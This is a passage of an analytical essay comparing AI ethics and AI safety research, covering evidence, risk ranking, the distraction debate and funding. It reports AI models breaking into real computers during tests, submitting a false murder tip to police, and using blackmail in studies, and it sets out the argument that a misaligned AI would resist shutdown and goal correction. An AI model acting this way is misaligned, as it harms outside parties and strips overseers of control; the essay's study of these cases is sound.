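An auditor would spend more time on the 81 days, asking who decided that a model could do invented tasks on live websites, whether anyone reviewed the records, and how quickly. Investigators asked much the same questions about Uber's managers after the crash in Tempe. Anthropic had the means to search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after some of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, the company scanned about 481 million records for similar cases. On 9 September,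 Anthropic reported finding nothing else of similar or worse severity. The police in Philadelphia heard about the tip four weeks after that.

The search was for serious break-ins, and Anthropic considers events like the tip much less severe, with "minimal real-world impact". That may be a fair description of one message in a spam folder, but the police saw it differently. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". A participatory designer would want some of those families to help decide what counts as severe. A fairness researcher could contribute very little here, because a single event has no error rate and no second group to compare it with.

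After its investigation, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents another false tip from the same kind of test, whatever the model's dispositions, but doesn't improve the model's judgement when customers connect it to the web. The slow report was a separate fault that better training wouldn't have prevented.

Both readings can be abused. Critics in AI ethics have long complained that talk of what a machine "did" takes the blame off the company that built and ran it. Safety researchers worry that a company will blame a faulty set-up instead of admitting that its model behaved badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called the earlier break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company later walked back the letter.

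### What counts as evidence

The Philadelphia police were complaining about something that had happened, which is the kind of evidence ethics researchers usually prefer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise found that the ethics papers they collected dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while the safety papers were about anticipating risks from AI capabilities.

Documented harm is hard to dismiss because it has already happened, but the evidence comes only after people have been hurt. The case against the Dutch government's fraud algorithm was strong because so many parents had already faced false accusations. Waiting for documented cases is the wrong policy for a disaster that would be irreversible. The evidence is also incomplete, because somebody has to notice the harm and write it down, and a newsroom is more likely to hear about a false murder tip than about a subtenant who closed a web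 page.

Lived experience fills some of the gaps in the records. A claimant who abandoned the form knows where she stopped and why, which the city couldn't have learned from its logs. But she can't tell whether the agent referred her claim because of her name or her lease, or how many other people had the same trouble. Researchers must also turn what she tells them into something an engineer can build. According to Roytburg and Miller, people on the engineering side complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often aren't specific enough to act on. In the housing case, researchers can easily make the request specific by asking the city to accept a longer list of documents, but many cases are harder.

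The great advantage of constructed tests is that researchers can run them before any harm occurs. However, a model may recognise the tests or have trained on similar ones, and the tests may measure the wrong thing. Roytburg and Miller mention the *safetywashing* critique, which objects to using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of ethical judgement. It rests on the finding that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, whether or not anyone has worked on its safety. A developer can then advertise ordinary progress as safety progress.

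A buyer can guard against this by asking how far a model's score exceeds what its general ability would predict:

extra safety = actual score − score expected from capability

Suppose that, across many models, a safety score rises by one point for every point of general ability. If the city's supplier offers a new model that scores 15 points higher on both, its safety score has risen only as much as its ability predicts. The new model may still be better for claimants, because it reads leases more accurately and so refers fewer eligible people by mistake. But the higher scores are not evidence about whether it cheats when the rent register is down, and a more capable model might cheat more convincingly.

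Forecasts have the weakest support, because nobody can check them until the date arrives. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. METR's judgement that risk was low applied to the models Anthropic had in July, which is a much safer claim than a prediction about the next ones. Still, a city signing a five-year contract for an agent has to guess what later versions will be able to do.

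Constructed tests can also help find harm that has already happened. If the agent invents landlords' replies in the safety researcher's register test, the auditor can check the agent's past notes against the emails it sent. If a note records a reply but the agent never emailed the landlord, the agent probably invented that reply in a real case, and the city could reopen the claim.

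## Why do they rank risks differently, and does one concern crowd out the other?

A city with money for only one of these studies would have to choose between comparing error rates across groups and checking whether its agent cheats. Governments and foundations face a similar choice on a much larger scale. Their decisions tend to depend on four separate questions: how capable AI will become, how much an uncertain but enormous harm should count, whether people who suffer injustice now should be helped first, and whether the main danger is AI systems or the companies that build them. A person can side with different camps on different questions, for example by expecting very powerful AI but seeing the companies as the main danger.

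### How capable will AI become?

The argument for catastrophic risk starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the argument. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then couldn't eat. An AI system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to protect itself, because it can't achieve any goal once someone switches it off. It would also have reason to gather resources and to stop people from changing its goal. Philosophers call these *instrumental goals*. People who tried to correct the mistake might therefore meet resistance. If the system had also improved its own design many times over, it could be far better than they are at planning and persuasion, and they would probably lose.

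This argument doesn't assume that the machine is conscious or hates anyone, but every step has to hold. A lot depends on the self-improvement step, since people can usually deal with a system that resists control if it is no cleverer than they are. Misuse is a more direct route to catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues mention that researchers easily repurposed an AI system built to design medicines, using it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

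Many ethics researchers think the argument overestimates what the technology can do. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji and three colleagues criticized policy debates for usually assuming that AI products work. Some products are designed for impossible tasks, such as reading criminal tendencies from a face. Others contain engineering mistakes, break down when conditions change, or never had the abilities the seller advertised. A regulator who starts with the ethics of such a product skips the question of whether it works, and ordinary consumer-protection and product-liability law may already offer a remedy.

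Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI is powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Better models come first, then useful products, then widespread adoption, and each stage has its own delays. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised them around electricity. Hospitals and courts are likely to adopt AI slowly too, often for good reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control very capable systems without solving alignment, with audits, monitoring, fail-safes and tight limits on what each system may access. If they are right, there will be time to notice accidents and learn from them.

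Gebru is more dismissive of the technology itself. In *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with the Chinese online newspaper 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), she maintained that chatbots are still stochastic parrots, despite what developers have added since GPT-3. She gave the example of an American military AI system that reported that an ordinary merchant ship was carrying nuclear material. A patrol was preparing to stop and board the ship when an officer discovered that the report was AI-generated and wrong.

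The ship example is awkward for both camps. It supports Gebru's point that people trust fluent text too readily, but it also shows that a system doesn't have to be highly capable to put many lives at risk. Since 2022, "it doesn't work" has become very hard to defend as a general description of the best models. It is still a good first suspicion about a particular product in use at a particular office, as the Watson project and Amsterdam's Smart Check showed.

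### The break-ins of 2026

Companies test whether a model can hack by asking it to attack simulated computers. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computers. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public repository where programmers get ready-made code. Meta and Google confirmed similar events (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

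Gebru was talking about another case, which involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In her account, OpenAI's researchers trained models to exploit security holes, the models did that when tested, and proper isolation would have kept them off the internet. She finds it absurd to describe this as a super-powerful AI getting loose, and asks why the testers hadn't secured the environment.

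Anthropic put more weight on the models' behaviour when it assessed its own cases. It admitted the misconfiguration but also judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

These explanations are compatible. As with the false tip in Philadelphia, cutting the connection prevents a repeat but doesn't improve the models' judgement, so a company that does nothing else is relying on never making the same mistake again.

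The incidents are stronger evidence about what models can do than about what goals they have. Models from several companies can now get into real organisations' systems, so it is hard to argue that they are too incapable to be dangerous. But Anthropic described models acting recklessly while carrying out an assigned task, which is very different from pursuing plans of their own. It found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, though these don't include a separate case that British government testers reported.

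The evidence of company negligence is more direct. Leaving a hacking test connected to the internet is an elementary mistake, and Gebru is right that experienced security engineers should inspect such tests. The evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is mixed. The ordinary controls they recommend would probably have prevented the break-ins, but slow adoption didn't protect the victims, because the harm occurred during testing, before any hospital or court had to decide whether to buy anything.

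### How much should a small chance of disaster count?

Suppose two people agree that AI probably won't cause a catastrophe. They may still disagree about how much effort to spend on preventing one. The usual safety argument multiplies:

expected deaths = chance of the disaster × number of people it would kill

With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction comes to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-10,000 chance comes to 800,000. In an older survey, machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI reached human level. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, defends the principle behind this calculation, which is that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. People already apply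 this principle to nuclear reactors and don't consider it hysterical.

The trouble is where the probabilities come from. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because they have records of many valves. There is no such record for human extinction, so the 5% is an opinion, and an opinion from a profession that stands to gain from its own importance. It is also the wrong number for setting a budget. A funder needs to know how much a particular project would reduce the risk:

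expected lives saved = reduction in the chance × number of people at risk

On this calculation, a project that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives, and one that cut it by one in a billion would save eight. Nobody can currently measure the difference between these two projects. By contrast, a randomised trial can measure the effect of a health programme.

This is a serious objection to precise-looking forecasts, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, since a funder who refuses to estimate the risk ends up acting as though it were zero. It does favour safety research that would be worth funding even if there were no chance of extinction, such as properly isolating a hacking test, over projects justified only by a very small probability of a very large harm.

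### Do people who are suffering now come first?

Longtermists count future people when they compare risks. According to Prospect, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill believes that even a small chance of AI destroying those people makes preventing it as high a priority as fighting climate change. The reasoning is attractive in simple cases. For example, burying waste that will poison somebody seems wrong even if the poisoning is 300 years away.

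But the numbers can lead to strange conclusions. If 100 trillion people could live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves 100,000 lives on average. Almost any present injustice looks small in comparison, even ones that nobody would tolerate in their own family. Prospect's columnist recommends humility instead, pointing out that people are bad at solving problems far from their own experience, as many failed development projects have shown.

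Critics concerned with justice object to ranking risks by adding up harms. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, lists low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries on the cusp of climate catastrophe among those already at risk. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she argues that waiting for a threat to everyone implies that harms to these groups "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world". In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru describes meeting similar reasoning in 2015, when she asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. He replied that climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could.

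Bristow and colleagues describe this as a difference between utilitarian values, which aim at the greatest total benefit, and prioritarian or egalitarian ones, which give extra weight to people who carry the heaviest burdens. A prioritarian counts the same month's rent as worth more to a claimant facing eviction than to her landlord. A simpler reason is responsibility. A city that wrongly withholds someone's benefit owes that particular person a remedy, and it can't meet that obligation by funding research that might help somebody else.

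I wouldn't take either argument as far as its keenest supporters do. People can worry about catastrophe without being longtermists, since the 80 million expected deaths above are all of people alive today. The justice argument doesn't have to rank catastrophe last either, because a disaster on that scale would also kill poor and marginalised people, who would probably have the fewest means of escape. If both sides accept this, much of their remaining disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is.

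### TESCREAL

Some critics reject the calculation because of where it came from. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The early ones hope to take humanity beyond its present biological limits, and rationalists try to improve human reasoning. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says the acronym avoided the need to list every connection each time a name came up. Nick Bostrom alone had ties to several of the movements. Gebru says she was mainly interested in the influence of eugenics.

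DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a paper in which Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most things people can. They trace the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps their makers avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can write safety protocols.

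The paper explains why people who fear AGI and people who are racing to build it so often know one another and share a vocabulary. It is much weaker as an argument against the risk, because a claim about what an AI system will do can be true even if the person who first made it had ugly beliefs. Bristow and colleagues also report complaints from inside and outside the safety community that the acronym TESCREAL runs distinct ideas together. Nor does the bundle predict what anyone wants done about AI. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen has called himself a TESCREAList, and he wants to speed AI up.

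A safety researcher who fears general systems could readily support the recommendation to build specialised ones, with a protocol for each, without accepting any of the claims about eugenics.

### Are the companies the danger, or the systems?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She argued that executives market faulty products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing law.

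Gebru told The Paper that a company that warns about its own dangerous model is telling the government that rivals mustn't have one, and is also advertising how powerful the model is. If the model then does damage, she said, people discuss the runaway machine instead of the company's incompetence. She worries that a company whose chatbot says something dangerous to a child will argue that the chatbot said it, not the company. In the November interview with Duran, she said the message she hears from the industry is that the right people will bring utopia if they control the machine, and anyone else will bring an apocalypse.

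One strength of this argument is that it doesn't depend on AI being weak. A very capable system would be worse than a poor one if an unaccountable company controlled it. The argument also fits the White House agreement, at least in that the standards were voluntary.

Safety researchers reply that better owners wouldn't remove the danger, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably do what its owner intends. Some have left their jobs over this. *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because of what he called the industry's recklessness. Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, announced his departure a few days later and wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all". These people blame the companies too, but they don't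 think the companies' conduct is the whole problem.

Gebru told 澎湃新闻 that she gives no credence to claims by people from these companies, because a scholar with something to say should publish a paper, data and code for others to check. That standard is reasonable for claims about what models can do, but too strict for a warning from an employee, who usually can't publish the company's code and is reporting partly on how the company behaves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, handles Coxon's claims more carefully in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thinks Coxon was in a position to describe what people inside the companies believe, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise.

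In October, Gebru told The Paper that the companies weren't ready to sell shares to the public and were using safety as an excuse for the delay. One test of that claim came on 19 November, when Anthropic went public, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Other parts of her argument are much harder to test, because a sincere warning and a self-serving one can use the same words, and companies may also believe what is profitable for them to believe. A warning matters for policy if it leads to rules that someone can enforce against the company issuing it.

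### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

The distraction argument became prominent again that September. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI in war. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the industry itself had imposed.

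Swoboda and colleagues break down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms. According to this argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, focuses public discussion on the future, and turns legislators towards problems that don't exist yet. They find little evidence for the causal steps they examine in detail. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the debate. But their basic complaint is fair, because attention, policy and money are different things and a claim about one needs its own evidence.

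Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, studied public attention in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Another read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

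Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, participants who read about it should rate those harms lower. The table shows the main effects of the existential headlines, with p-values adjusted for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
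|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| Same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

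The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. Only one result in the table suggests distraction, the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, and it falls just short of statistical significance. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. People in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, and more likely to cause them, than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

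*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took this as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants read five headlines once, whereas the public in September 2026 had weeks of them. The ratings also didn't make participants choose between the dangers. Someone can give both a nine out of ten, but a newspaper can't put both at the top of the front page.

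*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides some evidence about which AI risks newspapers cover. The researchers gathered 42,853 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify the 47,731 harms described in the articles, then sorted the harms into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety and cognitive risks. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

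So extinction didn't dominate the news, even in a period that included the 2023 letters. Critics are right that the environment got little coverage, but four other subjects got more than extinction did. The study's team couldn't retrieve most of the articles it had found, often because of paywalls, and the data stop two years before the latest wave of warnings. We also can't infer from a ranking what editors would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

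### Has it distracted governments and funders?

No experiment has tested whether one concern crowds out the other in legislation, and people can interpret the record in different ways. The critics' best example is the Bletchley summit, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one with the effects on society. The organisers defended this by saying that other international bodies and national governments were already handling problems such as bias.

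Governments continued to address AI's current harms during the debate over extinction risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests, but it also covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and workers' rights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. European legislators added duties for makers of large general-purpose models to the AI Act and kept its rules on hiring, credit and benefits. New rules on automated discrimination in employment took effect in California and Illinois in 2025 and 2026, years after the debate began.

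The European Union has delayed some protections against present harms, but lobbying against regulation seems a better explanation than concern about extinction. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, while the Digital Omnibus has postponed those for high-risk uses such as hiring. A critic could cite this as evidence of crowding out, though supporters of the delay mostly talked about costs to business and unfinished technical standards, not extinction. Lobbying against regulation can hurt both camps. If Gebru is right about the White House agreement, voluntary promises are displacing binding law, which safety researchers have as much reason to mind as she does.

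Safety researchers also argue that the two concerns usually support each other, because more capable AI would make present harms worse. A more capable agent could take over more of a city's decisions, so any bias in it would affect more claimants. Better models also make fraud and surveillance cheaper. Anyone who wants to reduce these harms has reason to care how fast AI capabilities grow, and rules on testing and liability help address both concerns.

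Policies that address one concern often help with the other, but not always. A government might license only a few companies to train the largest models, because a few are easier to monitor than hundreds. This could reduce catastrophic risk but concentrate power in the firms that ethics researchers distrust. Gebru dislikes the phrase "slow down AI" because it assumes that AI can develop in only one way. She would rather see small organisations around the world build small models for particular tasks, and a badly drafted licence could make that harder.

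The distraction argument is most plausible in principle, and least tested, when it is about funding. Survey participants don't allocate grants, so Hoes and Gilardi's results could be entirely correct and a foundation's board could still move a grant from an auditing group to an alignment laboratory after reading the same headlines. A small number of people make such decisions, and they don't resemble a survey sample. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, counts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

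Suppose a foundation spends its entire AI budget of $10 million a year on fairness. If it moves $4 million of that to safety, fairness researchers lose $4 million. If the extinction debate instead persuades it to add $4 million for safety, fairness researchers lose nothing, though their share of the budget falls from 100% to about 71%. A falling share therefore doesn't prove crowding out. To show crowding out, someone would have to follow individual funders over time and estimate what each would otherwise have spent on fairness.

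Swoboda and colleagues apply similar reasoning to private investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion while talk of extinction was spreading. They think ChatGPT's success explains both, since it attracted investors and alarmed researchers.

### Is AI ethics too vague to act on?

According to Bristow and colleagues, members of the safety camp think that fixing today's algorithmic harms while ignoring uncontrollable AI may be wasted effort. They also say that critics offer insults instead of arguments, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect". Engineers' more practical complaint is about vague calls for "justice".

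This criticism is fair for some of the literature. A developer can't do much with a paper that tells her to "centre marginalised voices" without specifying whose, at what stage, or with what power. Mushkani proposes that participatory projects state all three, in effect admitting that many haven't.

It is wrong to call the whole field vague, and people sometimes call a demand vague when they mean that it is expensive. Engineers can measure a false positive rate and fill in the headings of a model card. Te Hiku's language specialists stopped a release for a specific reason, the pronunciation of "wh". Even the advice that engineers most dislike, not to build the system at all, is clear, and Amsterdam understood it when benefit recipients gave it.

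Safety research also uses vague words, such as "alignment". Bristow and colleagues point out that it may mean following a person's goals, interests, stated preferences or values, and these can conflict. They add that people who have long been disadvantaged may learn to want less than would be good for them, so a system that gave them what they asked for could keep them disadvantaged. An engineer aligning the city's housing agent would still have to find out from claimants what they need, and she might well start with those who gave up when asked for a lease.

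## Who employs and pays the researchers?

Gebru's charge that talk of safety serves the AI companies is partly about employment, because many well-known safety researchers work for those companies. Ethics researchers have employers and donors too. A researcher's workplace affects which models she can examine, what she can publish and which problems she takes up.

| Setting | Social-good research | AI safety research |
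|---|---|---|
| Universities | MIT Media Lab; Emory's Atlanta network | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley |
| Companies | Google's classroom trials of Gemini | Teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Nonprofits | DAIR, ARMMAN | METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research |
| Governments | American tests of face recognition | Britain's AI Security Institute; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

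University researchers can usually publish what they like, but they have little computing power. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by the news outlet Transformer. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. The shortage hurts some projects much more than others. Buolamwini and Gebru could test face-analysis products by sending in photographs, but a researcher who wants to fit a probe to a model's internal activity needs its weights.

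Universities are better suited to slow work with local partners. Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026) describes a network of Atlanta universities that has given community projects more than $150,000 in small grants. One project, with the Housing Justice League, documented unlawful evictions and led to a collaboration with the mayor's housing lab.

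Company researchers are closer to the newest models, though some report having little more access than academics. Their employer also decides what they may publish. A former OpenAI employee described to the publication Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review. Google's dispute with Gebru over "Stochastic Parrots" was similar. Companies do publish some bad news, as Kutasov's team did when it described Anthropic's own models using blackmail, but outsiders can't tell how many papers went unpublished.

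Safety nonprofits usually depend on companies for access to models and on donors for salaries. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has not accepted payment from the leading AI companies for running evaluations. It still has to compete with them for staff, which is expensive. The average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary.

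Government institutes don't need donors, but they struggle to keep staff. Alexander Berger, who runs the largest funder of AI safety, makes this point about the American and British institutes in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). His own organisation funds some of the competition for staff, and recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the British institute.

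### Conferences, preprints and forum posts

Ethics researchers publish much of their work at peer-reviewed conferences. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 papers, up from 812 the year before. The organisers rejected 52 for breaking submission rules and sent each of the others to three anonymous reviewers. They accepted 325 papers, or 33% of submissions: 109 in the first round and 216 of the 304 for which they had requested revisions. Of the accepted papers, 115 were mainly about evaluation, 40 about power and practice, and 30 about law and policy.

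FAccT made its final decisions in April, three months after its January deadline. Many safety researchers consider that too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Researchers like him often release preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) or post their results on the forum LessWrong.

Safety researchers outside universities also have reasons other than speed for avoiding the usual venues. When Krueger asked them why, some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper. Researchers who study language processing complain that, as a result, newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods.

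Peer review has its own faults. FAccT's organisers admit that some reviews lacked useful detail and that some reviewers stopped responding. A LessWrong post is free to read and can get detailed criticism within days, but the critics mostly come from one community. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits only authors whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify.

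The contrast isn't absolute, since Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found hundreds of peer-reviewed safety papers. Safety researchers also have more places to meet than in 2021, when *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* noted that the field had no conference of its own. One newer venue, IASEAI, is meant for both camps. Experts whom Bo and colleagues interviewed liked it but thought it still leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

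### A study of the safety community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, studied how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself. They call it an *epistemic community*, meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined its forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

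Ahmed and her colleagues argue that community building and research reinforce each other, and that members' jobs in industry, universities and policy spread their ideas further. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds forums where people discuss how to do the most good, and decides to work on AI risk. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. By then one community has shaped her values, her career and the evidence she reads.

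Other evidence fits this account. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. METR has hired people from AI companies, from AI safety's main funder and from a careers service linked to effective altruism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's study to warn against relying heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes a code under which researchers would share their materials publicly, so that outsiders could check a claim without knowing who made it.

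Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left out the ethics community, so their study can't show that safety researchers are more closed than anyone else. Someone could probably describe a similar path through FAccT, with different books. The safety community is unusual in that the people who share its ideas also control so much of its money.

### Grants, pledges and projections

Berger's organisation is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have provided most of its money. Coefficient Giving also supports global health and farm animal welfare. It directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives separate figures for AI safety.

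On the social-good side, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla, founded Humanity AI (2026) to make grants together. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, also funds community groups and announces its latest awards in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

Some of these funders' headline figures are grants to named recipients, some are promises, and some are forecasts, so adding them up would be meaningless.

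| Funder | Amount | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million | Committed | AI safety and security, including training newcomers |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | Committed | Same |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Projection for the year | Same |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Pledge | AI in the public interest, including education, work and culture |
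| Humanity AI open call, September 2026 | $10 million | Offered to applicants | Community-led projects |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2026 | $50 million | Grants to 163 nonprofits | Exploring AI in local services, arts and journalism |

If Humanity AI spends its pledge evenly, it will give away $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient committed to safety in 2025. The gap in research funding is probably wider, because much of Humanity AI's money will go to work that isn't research. The OpenAI Foundation's grants, which average about $307,000, can also go to projects that aren't research, such as a jazz workshop's searchable concert archive. These figures leave out company salaries, ordinary university budgets and most spending on health and poverty projects that use AI, so they don't give a total for either field.

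The funders also work at very different speeds. Humanity AI gave American nonprofits six weeks to apply for a share of its $10 million. Coefficient Giving approved the same amount for a single institute 12 days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up the institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient values speed because it thinks very powerful AI may arrive within a few years. A foundation that wants communities to set the agenda has to give them time to learn about the grants.

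Coefficient dominates private safety funding. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the next-largest funder in 2025, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million. The bulletin's numbers are often best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) argues that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its dataset of itemised grants totals about $335 million for 2024 to mid-2026, including $159 million from the British institute. But Coefficient's own figures for just 2024 and 2025 come to $519 million. The dataset must have missed a lot of private money, so it can't show that governments now pay for most of the field.

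### After Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing in November could change the scale of this funding. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, and nonprofits aren't counting on an immediate windfall.

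The dollar value of a promise made in shares depends on the share price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* puts Anthropic's value in February at $380 billion. By the time the company listed, it was worth about $1.5 trillion. The founders' $112 billion would have been worth roughly $28 billion at February's valuation, and a fall in the share price could reduce it just as quickly.

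The forecasts are even less certain. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that AI fortunes could add at least $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger told Smith that the figure would be about $40 billion if donors spent 10% of their assets each year. Both estimates covered all causes, from malaria to animal welfare, and assumed that OpenAI would also list its shares.

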